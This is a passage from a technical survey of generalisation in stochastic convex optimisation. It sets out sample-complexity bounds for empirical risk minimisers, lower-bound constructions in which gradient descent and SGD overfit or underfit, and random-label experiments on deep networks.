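examples. Then, with probability at least 3/4, every point x with F_S(x) ≤ F_S(x_D) + ε also has F(x) ≤ F(x_D) + 40ε. This covers every ERM, and every approximate ERM with a tolerance of ε. Apart from constants and the logarithm, the bound matches Feldman's lower bound.

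The improvement from d/ε² to d/ε is possible because the number of heads varies less for a coin that rarely lands heads than for a nearly fair one. Telling whether a coin's probability of heads is 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε takes order 1/ε² tosses. If the probability is instead either ε or 2ε, order 1/ε tosses are enough, because after n tosses the expected numbers of heads differ by εn, while the actual number typically varies by only about √(εn). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 tosses instead of 10,000.

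Uniform convergence requires estimating each candidate's risk to within ε, which is like the nearly fair coin problem. Carmon and colleagues found a quantity that identifies a bad candidate and behaves like the coin that rarely lands heads.

### The divergence at the best candidate

The idea is easiest to see when the losses have gradients everywhere and the best candidate x_D lies inside the ball, not on its surface. The Bregman divergence of a loss f at x is the height of its graph above the plane that touches the graph at x_D:

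B_f(x) = f(x) − f(x_D) − ⟨∇f(x_D), x − x_D⟩.

Convexity makes this number non-negative for every example. It is at most 4 because two points of the ball are at most 2 apart, so f(x) − f(x_D) and the inner product are each at most 2 in absolute value.

The expected gradient at x_D is zero because x_D minimises F and lies inside the ball. The last term therefore vanishes on average, so each training example gives a value of B_f(x) between 0 and 4 whose expected value is the excess risk of x, F(x) − F(x_D).

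The plain difference f(x) − f(x_D) has the same mean, but it can be positive on some examples and negative on others. It may be close to 1 or −1 on every example and still have a mean of only ε. A non-negative number with a small mean cannot often be large. If it lies between 0 and 4 and has mean μ, its variance is at most 4μ. Bernstein's inequality, which improves on Hoeffding's when the variance is small, then gives

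P(average divergence on the sample ≤ μ/2) ≤ exp(−μn/40).

Hoeffding's inequality would put μ² in the exponent instead of μ.

In Feldman's construction, x_D is the origin, where every gradient is zero, and the divergence at w̄ is 1/2 if the example contains w and 0 otherwise. In the version with biased coins, an example contains w with probability 2ε. The upper and lower bounds for ERM therefore depend on the same event, in which all n examples miss something that occurs with probability of order ε.

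### From one candidate to the whole ball

A candidate is bad if its excess risk is above 10ε. The rest of the proof shows that an ERM can output a bad candidate only if that candidate's divergence on the sample is misleadingly small, and that no candidate is likely to have such a divergence. Constants aside, this part of the proof has three steps.

1. **Control one gradient.** The vector ∇F_S(x_D) is an average of n independent vectors of length at most 1. Each has mean zero, because x_D does not depend on the sample. The expected squared length of the average is at most 1/n in any dimension, so with order 1/ε² examples its length is probably at most ε.
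2. **Bound the divergence of an ERM output.** If x minimises the empirical risk, then F_S(x) − F_S(x_D) ≤ 0. The average divergence of x on the sample is therefore at most −⟨∇F_S(x_D), x − x_D⟩, which by step 1 is at most 2ε. If x is bad, the expected divergence is above 10ε, so the sample shows less than a quarter of it.
3. **Take a union bound.** Cover the ball with (12/ε)^d points so that every candidate has one within ε/3. The cover point nearest a bad output has an expected divergence above 9ε and an average on the sample below 3ε. For any one cover point this has probability at most exp(−εn/5). Multiplying by the number of points gives (12/ε)^d·exp(−εn/5), which is small once n exceeds a constant times d·ln(12/ε)/ε.

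Step 1 produces the term 1/ε² and step 3 the term d/ε. For linear losses, such as the one-dimensional problem in which the loss is either x or −x, the divergence is always zero, so all the difficulty is in step 1. In the biased version of Feldman's problem, the gradients at x_D are zero, and all the difficulty is in step 3. Carmon and colleagues remark that a rate of d/ε usually occurs in learning without noise and a rate of 1/ε² in learning with noise, and find it somewhat surprising that one problem combines the two.

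If the losses have corners or x_D lies on the surface of the ball, the expected gradient at x_D need not be zero. But we can choose a subgradient for each loss so that their average G satisfies ⟨G, x − x_D⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in the ball. The excess risk of x is then the rise ⟨G, x − x_D⟩ of the average tangent plane plus the expected divergence, and both are non-negative. If the plane rises a lot between x_D and x, so does the tangent plane of F_S, by the argument of step 1. The graph of F_S lies above that plane, so x cannot be an ERM output. If the plane rises only a little, the divergence makes up most of the excess risk, and steps 2 and 3 apply.

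In other norms the d/ε term stays the same, and only the number of samples needed to control the gradient changes. Carmon and colleagues express this number through the Rademacher complexity of linear functions. In the ℓ∞ norm, it raises the requirement to d/ε².

### Three different sample sizes

The proof uses a cover and a union bound, like the classical proof of uniform convergence, but it rules out a different event. Uniform convergence requires accurate estimates everywhere, even at points that no minimiser would return. In Feldman's 600-dimensional problem, the kind of point that violates uniform convergence at 3,200 examples still has a divergence of about 0.20 on the sample, against a true value of 0.25, so it remains clearly worse than the minimum.

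The upper bound therefore proves that ERM and uniform convergence have different sample complexities. Uniform convergence, the worst ERM and the best algorithm all require sample sizes of different orders, unlike in binary classification. The table compares the three sample sizes for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Order of growth | Examples |
|---|---|---|
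| Uniform convergence over the ball | d/ε² | 10,000,000,000 |
| Every ERM succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| The best algorithm succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

An arbitrary ERM therefore needs a hundredth of the examples that uniform convergence needs, but 10,000 times as many as SGD. Higher accuracy widens the gap between uniform convergence and ERM, because their ratio is 1/ε, but narrows the gap between ERM and SGD. At ε = 1/d, the worst ERM and SGD both need about d² examples (10^12 here), up to constants and logarithms.

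With the proven constants included, the sample bounds from the theorem and from uniform convergence differ by a factor of about 17 rather than 100. Guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.01 from the theorem as stated requires ε = 0.00025, and therefore about 1.4 × 10^11 examples. The covering argument for uniform convergence requires about 2.4 × 10^12 for the same guarantee.

ERM needs relatively few extra examples to achieve high confidence. Cheng and colleagues list all three sample sizes with their dependence on the failure probability δ, and in each case ln(1/δ) multiplies only the term 1/ε². (Their entry for ERM leaves out the factor ln(1/ε) that the known proof requires.) When δ is one in a million, ln(1/δ) is about 14, which adds about 140,000 examples to the 100 million in the example above.

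### A single minimiser that overfits

The bound of Carmon and colleagues concerns the worst ERM. In Feldman's problem the worst ERM is very unusual, because almost every minimiser is also optimal on the population. Burla and Livni showed that the only minimiser can be a bad one. For every n, they construct convex, 1-Lipschitz losses in 6n dimensions such that, with probability at least 1/2 over n examples, the empirical risk has exactly one minimiser and its excess risk is above a positive constant that does not depend on n. SGD still learns this problem at its usual rate of 1/√n.

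Such a failure cannot occur at sample sizes much larger than d/6, because by the upper bound above, every ERM reaches any fixed accuracy once n exceeds some constant times d.

In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a problem where the unique empirical risk minimiser generalises poorly. Their example needed a dimension exponential in the number of samples n, and a learner that stopped exponentially close to the minimum could still generalise well.

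Burla and Livni start from the version of Feldman's function that uses an error-correcting code, where the bad ERM is the codeword for a message with −1 at the positions in the sample and +1 at all others. The origin has the same empirical risk as this codeword, so they need to add convex terms that make the codeword's empirical risk strictly lower.

Adding a random linear term to each loss would almost always stop the origin from being a minimiser, because the average of these terms over the sample is almost never exactly flat. But the average may not slope down towards the bad codeword. Linear losses have uniform convergence in any dimension, so the average slopes towards all codewords are simultaneously within order 1/√n of their expected values. Those expected values do not depend on the sample, whereas the bad codeword does, so no choice of noise can favour every codeword that might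 turn out to be the bad one.

### Recording the sample and looking up the codeword

In the successful construction, the candidate has two parts, x = (y, u). The code part y has 4n coordinates and will end up pointing at the bad codeword. The message part u has 2n coordinates, one for each position that an example can name. The loss on position i, drawn uniformly from the 2n positions, is

f(x, i) = h(y, i) − ⟨u, δ_i⟩ + max{p(y, u), 0} + (κ/2)·‖u‖² + (λ/2)·‖y‖².

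Here h is Feldman's function, with the height of its floor adjusted.

**The message part records the sample.** The vector δ_i equals 1/n − 2 at position i and 1/n everywhere else. The sum of these vectors over the sample equals 1 − 2r at a position that occurs r times, so it equals 1 at a position that is absent. With n = 2 and a sample containing positions 1 and 3, the sum is (−1, +1, −1, +1), which is the bad ERM's message. Because of the term −⟨u, δ_i⟩, minimising the empirical risk moves u towards this sum. The term has no effect on the population risk, because δ_i averages to zero over all 2n positions i.

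**A linking term turns the record into a codeword.** For a message v, let v̂ be its codeword, scaled to unit length. The linking term is

p(y, u) = max over all messages v of [a·⟨v, u⟩ − b·⟨v̂, y⟩],

where b is much smaller than a. The first part therefore decides which v attains the maximum, and it is the message whose signs agree with those of u. The loss then includes a charge of a·⟨v, u⟩ for having recorded this message, and a discount that grows as y moves towards v̂. Minimising the loss means taking the discount, which moves y towards the bad codeword.

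A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the linking term is allowed, although it works like a lookup table with 2^(2n) entries. The entries are all fixed before the data arrive, and the sample only determines which one is active. The average of the δ_i has length of order 1/√n, so the recorded signal is as weak as the noise in the failed attempt. But the linking term uses only the signs of the coordinates, which are always defined because each coordinate of the sum of the δ_i is an odd number and so never zero.

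The two squared terms make the empirical risk strongly convex, so it has a single minimiser, whose code part is y = (b/λ)·v̂. Feldman's function h does not shift this minimiser, because the bad codeword belongs to none of the sets in the sample and h therefore stays at its minimum on every training example. But at least half of the 2n positions are missing from the sample, and h exceeds its minimum on those.

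The origin minimises the population risk, because every term of F takes its lowest value there. The constant in the result is small. After we rescale the losses to be 1-Lipschitz, the proof gives an excess risk of at most ρ/84, which is less than 0.006 because ρ, a property of the code, is below 1/2. The general guarantee for SGD falls below this level only when n exceeds about 28,000.

### Approximate minimisers

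Strong convexity also means that most attempts to avoid this failure by stopping early don't work. If the empirical risk is λ-strongly convex, any point whose empirical risk is within τ of the minimum lies within √(2τ/λ) of the minimiser. Burla and Livni take λ of order n^(−3/2). Every approximate ERM whose tolerance τ is a small enough multiple of n^(−3/2) therefore fails too, because it is so close to the minimiser that its population risk is nearly as bad.

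This also answers the harder question Feldman raised alongside uniqueness, whether the bad minimiser can beat every good point by at least one over a polynomial in d. It can, because the margin is of order n^(−3/2) and n = d/6. An optimiser can reach that precision in a polynomial number of steps, and Burla and Livni use this to derive a new lower bound for gradient descent.

At a coarser tolerance of order n^(−1/2), every convex problem has a good approximate minimiser, because the squared-norm penalty yields one whose excess risk is of the same order. Nobody knows whether all approximate minimisers can be bad at tolerances between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, that range runs from 0.000001, where every solution can be bad, to 0.01, where at least one is good.

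The construction above cannot settle this. Setting the code part of the minimiser to zero while keeping the message part raises the empirical risk by b²/(2λ), which is at most of order n^(−3/2), but lowers the excess risk to order 1/√n. A proof for larger tolerances would need a stronger link between the recorded sample and the bad codeword.

Burla and Livni also prove a version for λ-strongly convex losses. When λ is between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), the unique minimiser can have excess risk of order 1/(λn^(3/2)), and so can every point within order 1/(λn³) of the minimum. The stability argument gives an upper bound of order 1/(λn), which is larger by a factor of √n.

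These bounds show how much curvature an ERM needs to match SGD's rate of 1/√n. If λ is at least 1/√n, the stability bound guarantees that rate. If λ is well below 1/n, the new lower bound rules it out in the worst case. For example, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.00001, the excess risk can be of order 0.1, compared with 0.01 for SGD. It is unknown whether an ERM is guaranteed to match SGD's rate when λ is between 1/n and 1/√n. In their 2026 conference slides, Burla and Livni also list smooth losses as an open case, because their lower bounds do not cover them.

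### Does a typical solution generalise?

The result bears on a thought experiment about neural networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, where Chiang, Ni and colleagues asked how well a random solution that fits the training data would generalise. Guess & Check finds such a solution by drawing random weights until they fit the data. According to the volume hypothesis, this solution would usually generalise well, because solutions that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than bad ones that fit equally well. The choice of optimiser would then matter little.

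The volume hypothesis holds in Feldman's original problem, where almost every minimiser generalises well, but it fails in Burla and Livni's problem. There, if Guess & Check accepts only points whose empirical risk is within a small multiple of n^(−3/2) of the minimum, every point it can accept generalises badly. So convexity alone does not make typical solutions generalise, and SGD's success on every convex problem must come from how it selects a solution.

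Burla and Livni acknowledge that they study generic minimisers but not generic problems. They show that for each n there is one convex problem in which all minimisers fail, but typical solutions may still be harmless in most practical problems. For generalised linear models, for instance, uniform convergence guarantees that every ERM succeeds. They defend the worst-case view on the ground that SGD and penalised ERM succeed on all convex problems, so any shared property of the minimisers that explained this success would have to hold in their problem too.

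The evidence on neural networks is mixed. Chiang and colleagues trained networks with gradient-free optimisers and found that generalisation did not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, ran Guess & Check on two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. The networks it found generalised worse than those trained by SGD.

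The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1. They worked out what Guess & Check would find, without running it, by estimating how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 and then 600 images.

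Architecture also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as the matrices become wider, Guess & Check deteriorates until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. With linear activations and suitably normalised weights, Guess & Check instead approaches perfect generalisation as the number of matrices in the product grows. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth they tried.

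## Whether gradient descent and SGD reach the bad minimisers, 2020 to 2026

A minimiser that overfits does more harm if an ordinary algorithm finds it. Ordinary algorithms don't find the bad minimisers in Feldman's original problem, because gradient descent never leaves the origin. Papers published between 2020 and 2026 showed that on other convex problems, gradient descent with its usual settings can overfit about as badly as the worst ERM. One-pass SGD always learns, but its output can have a large training loss, and a second pass over the same data can make it overfit.

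### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent starts at the origin and takes T steps of the form

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η∇F_S(x_t)),

where η is the step size and Π moves any point outside the unit ball back to the nearest point of the ball. The gradient of F_S is the average of the gradients (or subgradients) of all n losses, so each step uses the whole sample. The output is the average of the points visited.

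For 1-Lipschitz losses, the output's empirical risk after T steps of size η is within order η + 1/(ηT) of the minimum. With n examples, the usual choice is T = n and η = 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, that means 10,000 steps of size 0.01, which bring the empirical risk to within about 0.01 of the minimum.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, gave the first bound on the excess risk of this method that does not depend on the dimension. On average it is at most of order

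1/(ηT) + ηT/n + η√T.

The first term is the optimisation error, which is large if the total length of the steps, ηT, is too small to reach the minimum. The other two terms come from stability. If the algorithm is run on two samples that differ in one example, the two average gradients at any point differ by at most 2/n, and over T steps of size η this separates the runs by order ηT/n.

The term η√T comes from the n − 1 losses that the samples share. If a loss has a corner, a gradient step can push two nearby points apart. For the loss |x|, a step of size 0.1 takes the point 0.001 to −0.099 and the point −0.001 to 0.099, so their distance grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Convexity limits this growth, as it did for the sample and population paths of gradient descent. Each step adds at most 4η² to the squared distance, so T steps produce a distance of at most 2η√T.

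With the usual settings, η√T equals 1 and the bound is useless. Taking much smaller steps, and many more of them, fixes this. For n = 10,000, choosing η = n^(−3/2) = 10^(−6) and T = n² = 10^8 makes all three terms equal to 0.01. One-pass SGD achieves an error of that order after 10^4 steps. Each full-batch step needs 10,000 gradients, so the full-batch run computes 10^12 gradients in total, compared with 10^4 for SGD. Bassily and colleagues show that no step-size schedule, even one that varies during the run, brings their bound down to order 1/√n in fewer than order n² steps.

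Smooth losses need far fewer steps. If a loss is β-smooth and the step size η is at most 2/β, a gradient step on that loss never moves two points further apart. Two runs on datasets that differ in one example can therefore be driven apart only by that example. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the resulting stability bound for T stochastic gradient steps, 2ηT/n for 1-Lipschitz losses, and the same argument covers full-batch steps. For β = 1, η = 1 and n = 10,000, 100 full-batch steps are enough to guarantee an excess risk of about 0.025. The need for 10^8 steps therefore comes from corners in the loss, or from bends sharp enough to act like corners.

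### Steering gradient descent to a bad point

A large term in an upper bound does not prove that gradient descent overfits. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that it can. They combined the hidden-coordinate losses of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with a steering term that Bassily and colleagues had used to make gradient descent unstable. The steering term is a version of what optimisation researchers call Nemirovski's function:

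N(x) = max{0, x₁, …, x_d}.

When some coordinates are positive, a subgradient step on N lowers only the largest, by η. If all coordinates start just above zero, gradient descent lowers one to about −η, then another. These steps are perpendicular, so after k of them the algorithm is at distance η√k from where it started.

On its own, N is harmless, because every point that gradient descent reaches this way minimises it. To cause overfitting, the steering has to act only on coordinates that every training example hides. Amir and colleagues achieve this by adding a tiny linear term to each loss. It pulls each coordinate that the example hides slightly upwards, and each coordinate that the example reveals downwards, 2n times as strongly. If even one of the n examples reveals a coordinate, the downward pull wins. The run then goes as follows:

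1. The first step lifts the coordinates that all n examples hide just above zero, and moves all the others just below zero.
2. Each later step lowers one hidden coordinate to about −η.
3. The training losses do not react, because each of them measures only the coordinates that its own example reveals.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the algorithm has lowered 50 hidden coordinates. The training loss is still close to zero. A fresh example reveals about 25 of the 50, so its loss is about 0.1·√25 = 0.5. The origin has a loss of about zero on every example.

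In general, the excess risk can be of order η√T + 1/(ηT), up to a constant cap. The first term is at most ε only if η ≤ ε/√T, and the second only if η ≥ 1/(εT). Both conditions can hold only if T ≥ 1/ε⁴, which is 10^8 for ε = 0.01. The slow settings from the stability bound are therefore the best possible, apart from constants.

Bassily and colleagues showed that SGD is unstable on the same losses as gradient descent. SGD still learns every convex problem, so instability alone would not have been enough for this result.

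Amir and colleagues also found that adding a squared-norm penalty does not reduce the number of steps needed. The exact minimiser of the penalised training loss generalises well, but gradient descent only approaches it. If the penalised loss is still Δ above its minimum when gradient descent stops, the excess risk can be of order √(Δ/λ) + λ. An excess risk of 0.01 then requires λ of about 0.01 and Δ of about 10^(−6). With a standard schedule of decreasing step sizes, reaching that Δ again takes about 10^8 steps.

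The construction's weakness is that it needs a very large dimension d. About T coordinates must be hidden in all n examples, and each coordinate has only a 2^(−n) chance of this. The theorem therefore requires d to be at least T·2^(n+5), which is about 4 × 10^33 for n = 100 examples and T = 100 steps. As a result, the construction shows only that the number of examples gradient descent needs must grow with log d.

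### Every full-batch method needs as many steps

Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021), in *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, extended the lower bound on the number of steps T to every method that uses the data only through the values and gradients of F_S. These methods include gradient descent with momentum, adaptive step sizes, added noise or any penalty that does not depend on the data. All of them need order 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, unless the number of examples grows with the dimension.

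Their problem has one good direction u, along which the population risk falls with slope ε. Apart from negligible terms, every gradient that the method receives is

−εu + e_i,

where e_i is the unit vector along a hidden coordinate i, which differs from one query to the next. A step against such a gradient therefore moves a little in the good direction and a lot in a bad one.

Suppose the method subtracts c times each of T such gradients. It moves εcT in the good direction, which lowers the population risk by ε²cT. It also lowers T hidden coordinates by c each. The resulting vector has length c√T and adds at least half of that to the population risk. Moving helps only if

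ε²cT > ½·c√T, that is, T > 1/(4ε⁴).

Unequal weights do no better, because equal weights give the shortest bad vector for the same progress. For ε = 0.01, the method needs more than 25 million gradients before it can improve on the origin. The first gradient contains the good direction, but the method can't separate that direction from the hidden coordinate.

A method that guessed the good direction would solve this problem in one step. To rule that out, the full proof randomly rotates the problem inside a space of much higher dimension. Directions that have not appeared in the gradients so far are then almost useless to the method.

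Dauber and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for any penalty, there are convex problems on which gradient descent does not approach the penalised solution, whatever reasonable step size it uses. *Never Go Full Batch* cites this result against the idea that gradient descent succeeds with very small steps because they act like a hidden penalty.

### From log d to the square root of d

Steering gradient descent to a bad minimiser without exponential dimension requires using Feldman's directions instead of hidden coordinates. His loss is flat within distance 1/2 of the origin, so gradient descent would have to take many steps in the missing direction before it did any harm. Feldman's directions are also only nearly perpendicular, so moves along different directions interfere.

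Schliserman and colleagues solved both problems by using T copies of Feldman's function, each with its own set of coordinates. They lowered the floor of each copy from 1/2 to 3η/32, so that a single step in each copy is enough. A steering term passes the missing direction w from one copy to the next. When copy k holds the vector (η/2)w, the next step adds (η/2)w to copy k + 1 and subtracts (3η/8)w from copy k, which leaves (η/8)w in copy k.

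The inner product of (η/8)w with w is η/8, which is above the floor, while its inner product with any other direction is at most η/64, which is below it. Each copy therefore stays at its floor on every training example but rises above it whenever a fresh example contains w. The copies combine like coordinates in a Euclidean norm, so an excess of order η in each of T copies produces an excess loss of order η√T, which is a constant with the usual settings.

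Each copy takes order n dimensions, so T = n copies take order n². Gradient descent in d dimensions can therefore fail until the number of examples reaches order √d.

### Putting the sample into the iterate

The missing direction depends on all n examples, but each gradient is computed from a single example. The theorem needs a rule, called a first-order oracle, for choosing a subgradient at a corner. If the rule could depend on the whole sample, it could always point towards a bad minimiser. A lower bound based on such a rule would be unfair, because the rule would make SGD fail too, so the rule may depend only on the current point and one example.

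Schliserman and colleagues get around this by recording the sample in the current point. The first step writes all n examples into a separate set of coordinates, and the next step uses this record to move towards the missing direction. Burla and Livni later reused this idea for their unique minimiser.

Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, records the sample and the step in only one extra coordinate. Livni assigns a number to each possible example, and every step moves the extra coordinate by an amount that depends on the average of these numbers over the sample. With suitable numbers, the coordinate's value identifies both the sample and the step.

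Livni's proof first lets the rule for choosing subgradients depend on the sample. It then replaces the loss with another convex loss whose only gradient at each point the run can visit is the one that rule would have returned. Such a loss exists because there are finitely many of these points and the extra coordinate keeps them apart. The failure therefore no longer depends on how the algorithm chooses among subgradients. The losses of Schliserman and colleagues also leave the algorithm no choice of subgradient, because a final step makes them differentiable by rounding off their corners very slightly. Their gradients still change far too quickly for the stability bound for smooth losses to help.

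### Gradient descent as bad as the worst ERM

Livni also raised the lower bound from √d to d, which required a better steering term. Nemirovski's function has no new coordinates left after d steps, so with d = 1,000, T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, it would move the algorithm only 0.01·√1,000, or about 0.32, instead of 1.

Livni's version adds differences between coordinates to the maximum, so that the algorithm can raise the same coordinate many times. With three coordinates, measured in units of η, the run goes

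(1,0,0), (1,1,0), (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,1,1), (2,2,0), (3,1,0), (3,1,1), (3,2,0), (3,2,1).

The simpler version would have stopped at (1,1,1) after three steps. With d coordinates, the staircase takes T steps to build, where T is of order d³, and its length is of order η·d^(3/2), or η√T.

For T up to d³/136, the excess risk can then be of order

min{d/n, 1}·min{η√T, 1}.

With the usual step size η = 1/√T, the second factor is 1 and the excess risk can be of order d/n. Adding the unavoidable error of order 1/√n gives the tight rate for the worst ERM, up to logarithmic factors. So in the worst case, gradient descent with its usual settings has no advantage over an arbitrary minimiser.

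The theorem describes how the error grows but doesn't establish how large it is in practice. With the theorem's constants, the proven excess risk is at most about 0.000007 for losses with Lipschitz constant 4. SGD's guaranteed upper bound on excess risk for such losses falls below that level only after about 3 × 10^11 examples.

It also leaves a gap when d is smaller than n and the steps are small. The lower bound is the product of d/n and η√T, while the known upper bounds give only the smaller of the two, ignoring constants. If both are 0.1, the lower bound is 0.01 and the upper bound is 0.1. Livni asks which bound is tight. If the lower bound is, gradient descent with small steps would do better than the worst ERM in low dimensions.

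### Training for too long

The remaining term of the stability bound, ηT/n, grows with the length of training even if the steps are tiny. Amir, Koren and Livni showed that an effect of this kind occurs, but their proof requires ηT to be larger than 2^(2n).

Burla and Livni's problem with a unique bad minimiser gives a far stronger result. Gradient descent with small steps brings the empirical risk to within order 1/(ηT) of its minimum. In their problem, every point within a small multiple of n^(−3/2) of the minimum overfits. Gradient descent therefore has a constant excess risk once ηT reaches order n^(3/2). Burla and Livni also analyse shorter runs directly and prove a lower bound of order

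√(ηT/n^(3/2)) whenever ηT > √n.

The table compares this with the stability bound for n = 10,000, ignoring constants and assuming η is small enough that η√T is negligible.

| Total step length ηT | Excess risk that can occur | Upper bound from stability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The two bounds agree at ηT = √n, which is also the best stopping point, but differ beyond it. At ηT = n, the stability bound is useless, but the lower bound is only n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as n grows. Livni had asked whether gradient descent can learn in any dimension with ηT of order n or more. Burla and Livni's result rules this out for ηT of order n^(3/2), but the range between n and n^(3/2) is still open.

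Their result restricts the candidates to the unit ball. Without that restriction, gradient descent can have an error of order ηT/n even in one dimension. This error arises because gradient descent can move far from the origin, where losses become arbitrarily large, so we can infer little from it about overfitting in the bounded problem.

For smooth losses, the stability bound has no η√T term but still has an ηT/n term. Burla and Livni's lower bounds do not cover smooth losses, so nobody knows how much long training can hurt in that case. Livni poses the question for losses with a fixed smoothness constant, where optimisation succeeds but ηT is at least of order n.

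### One-pass SGD can fit its training data badly

SGD's guarantee bounds population risk, and its proof does not use the training loss of the output. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) showed in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this training loss can be large. In their problem, one-pass SGD with steps of size 1/√n has the usual excess population risk of order 1/√n, but its training loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. They call this benign underfitting.

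The losses again have the form ‖α ∗ x‖ plus steering terms, but now each mask reveals each coordinate only with a tiny probability, so the population risk is close to zero everywhere in the ball. The dimension is so large that before each step t, all t − 1 previous examples have some revealed coordinates in common. The steering terms record these coordinates in extra dimensions and make SGD lower one of the recorded coordinates by η. Later examples almost certainly hide the chosen coordinate, so no later step moves it back.

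After the pass, about n coordinates equal −η. The loss on example i depends on the n − i of them that SGD changed after processing that example, so it is about η√(n − i). Averaged over the training sample, this is about (2/3)·η√n, or 0.67 when η = 1/√n. The final point has almost no loss on new examples, and the origin would have had a training loss near zero.

Here the generalisation gap is large and negative, so no method that works by proving a small gap can explain why SGD succeeds on this problem. Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence fails because the restricted class must always include SGD's output, where the gap is large. Stability fails too, since a stable algorithm would have a small gap on average. The classical proof still works because it does not rely on a small gap.

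Adding a penalty does not remove the effect either. With λ-strongly convex losses and the standard step sizes, the gap can still be of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing it to order 1/√n would require λ to be at least about 1, which would greatly worsen the population risk.

Koren and colleagues prove that the opposite gap is small for one-pass SGD with convex losses. On average, the output's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most order 1/√n. This is because the lowest empirical risk is on average at most order 1/√n below the lowest population risk. If it were much lower, the penalised ERM, which has nearly minimal empirical risk and a small gap, would have a population risk below the lowest possible value. The argument requires every loss to be convex. If only their average is convex, SGD's population risk can exceed its empirical risk by order η²n, which is a constant when η = 1/√n.

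The original construction needs a dimension of at least 2^(4n log n). Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to n², up to logarithmic factors, with the same copies and records they used for gradient descent.

### More than one pass

In practice, SGD usually goes through the data several times. The classical guarantee no longer applies from the second pass on, because the current point already depends on the example used to test it.

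When SGD runs for n steps and draws each example at random from the n training examples, with replacement, it repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them. Koren and colleagues prove that this version still learns at the optimal rate of 1/√n. They use a weighted average of the iterates that favours the early ones, because most early draws are examples that SGD has not used before. This version also fits the training data well, so its generalisation gap is small, even though it is not stable.

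In 2025, Shira Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni proved that with steps of size 1/√n, a second pass of SGD over the data can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. From the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where η is the step size and T is the total number of steps. Full-batch gradient descent has the same rate, as does SGD that samples with replacement, after order n·log n steps (n·log n is about 92,000 for n = 10,000).

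With smaller steps, the error falls as the number of steps T grows, but only slowly. The best step size is T^(−3/4), which gives an error of order T^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples and two passes, that is about 0.08, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for one pass with larger steps. SGD needs about 10,000 passes with steps of size 10^(−6) to get back to 0.01.

Extra passes improve the fit to the training data, but more slowly than one might expect. Koren and colleagues show that if SGD shuffles the n examples and makes K passes, its empirical risk can remain of order n^(−1/4)·K^(−3/4) above the minimum for every fixed step size. Reshuffling before each pass can guarantee order n^(−1/4)·K^(−1/2), while sampling with replacement guarantees 1/√(nK) for the same number of steps. With 10,000 examples and 16 passes, these rates are about 0.013, 0.025 and 0.0025. Shuffling can therefore be worse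 than sampling with replacement for losses with corners, although it can be better for smooth losses.

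## Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 argument about deep networks

The failures so far come from convex problems that researchers designed to be difficult. An experiment with deep networks on ordinary data raised the same doubt about uniform convergence.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers twice on the same images, once with the real labels and once with random labels. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A network with about 1.65 million weights fitted all 50,000 labels in both cases. It classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the real labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. The optimiser settings were the same in both runs, and random labels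 slowed training only by a small constant factor.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network also fitted 95.2% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, networks even fitted the training labels when the images were pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the training data, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

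These networks are far larger than they need to be to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, about 103,000 weights are enough. The proof projects the points onto a line and gives each point its own ReLU unit, which switches on just before that point, so the network can match the labels one at a time from left to right.

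A guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value in both runs. With random labels, the generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points. The guarantee must be at least that large, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 points with real labels. VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class both have this problem. So does uniform stability, because its constant must hold for every possible sample, including randomly labelled ones.

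Explicit regularisation doesn't account for the difference either. With weight decay (a squared-norm penalty) and random image cropping, the network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them. Weight decay also didn't stop the network from fitting random labels.

None of this shows that deep networks generalise badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that an informative bound has to use something beyond the architecture, such as margins, weight norms or the bias of the training algorithm.

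### Counting only what training finds

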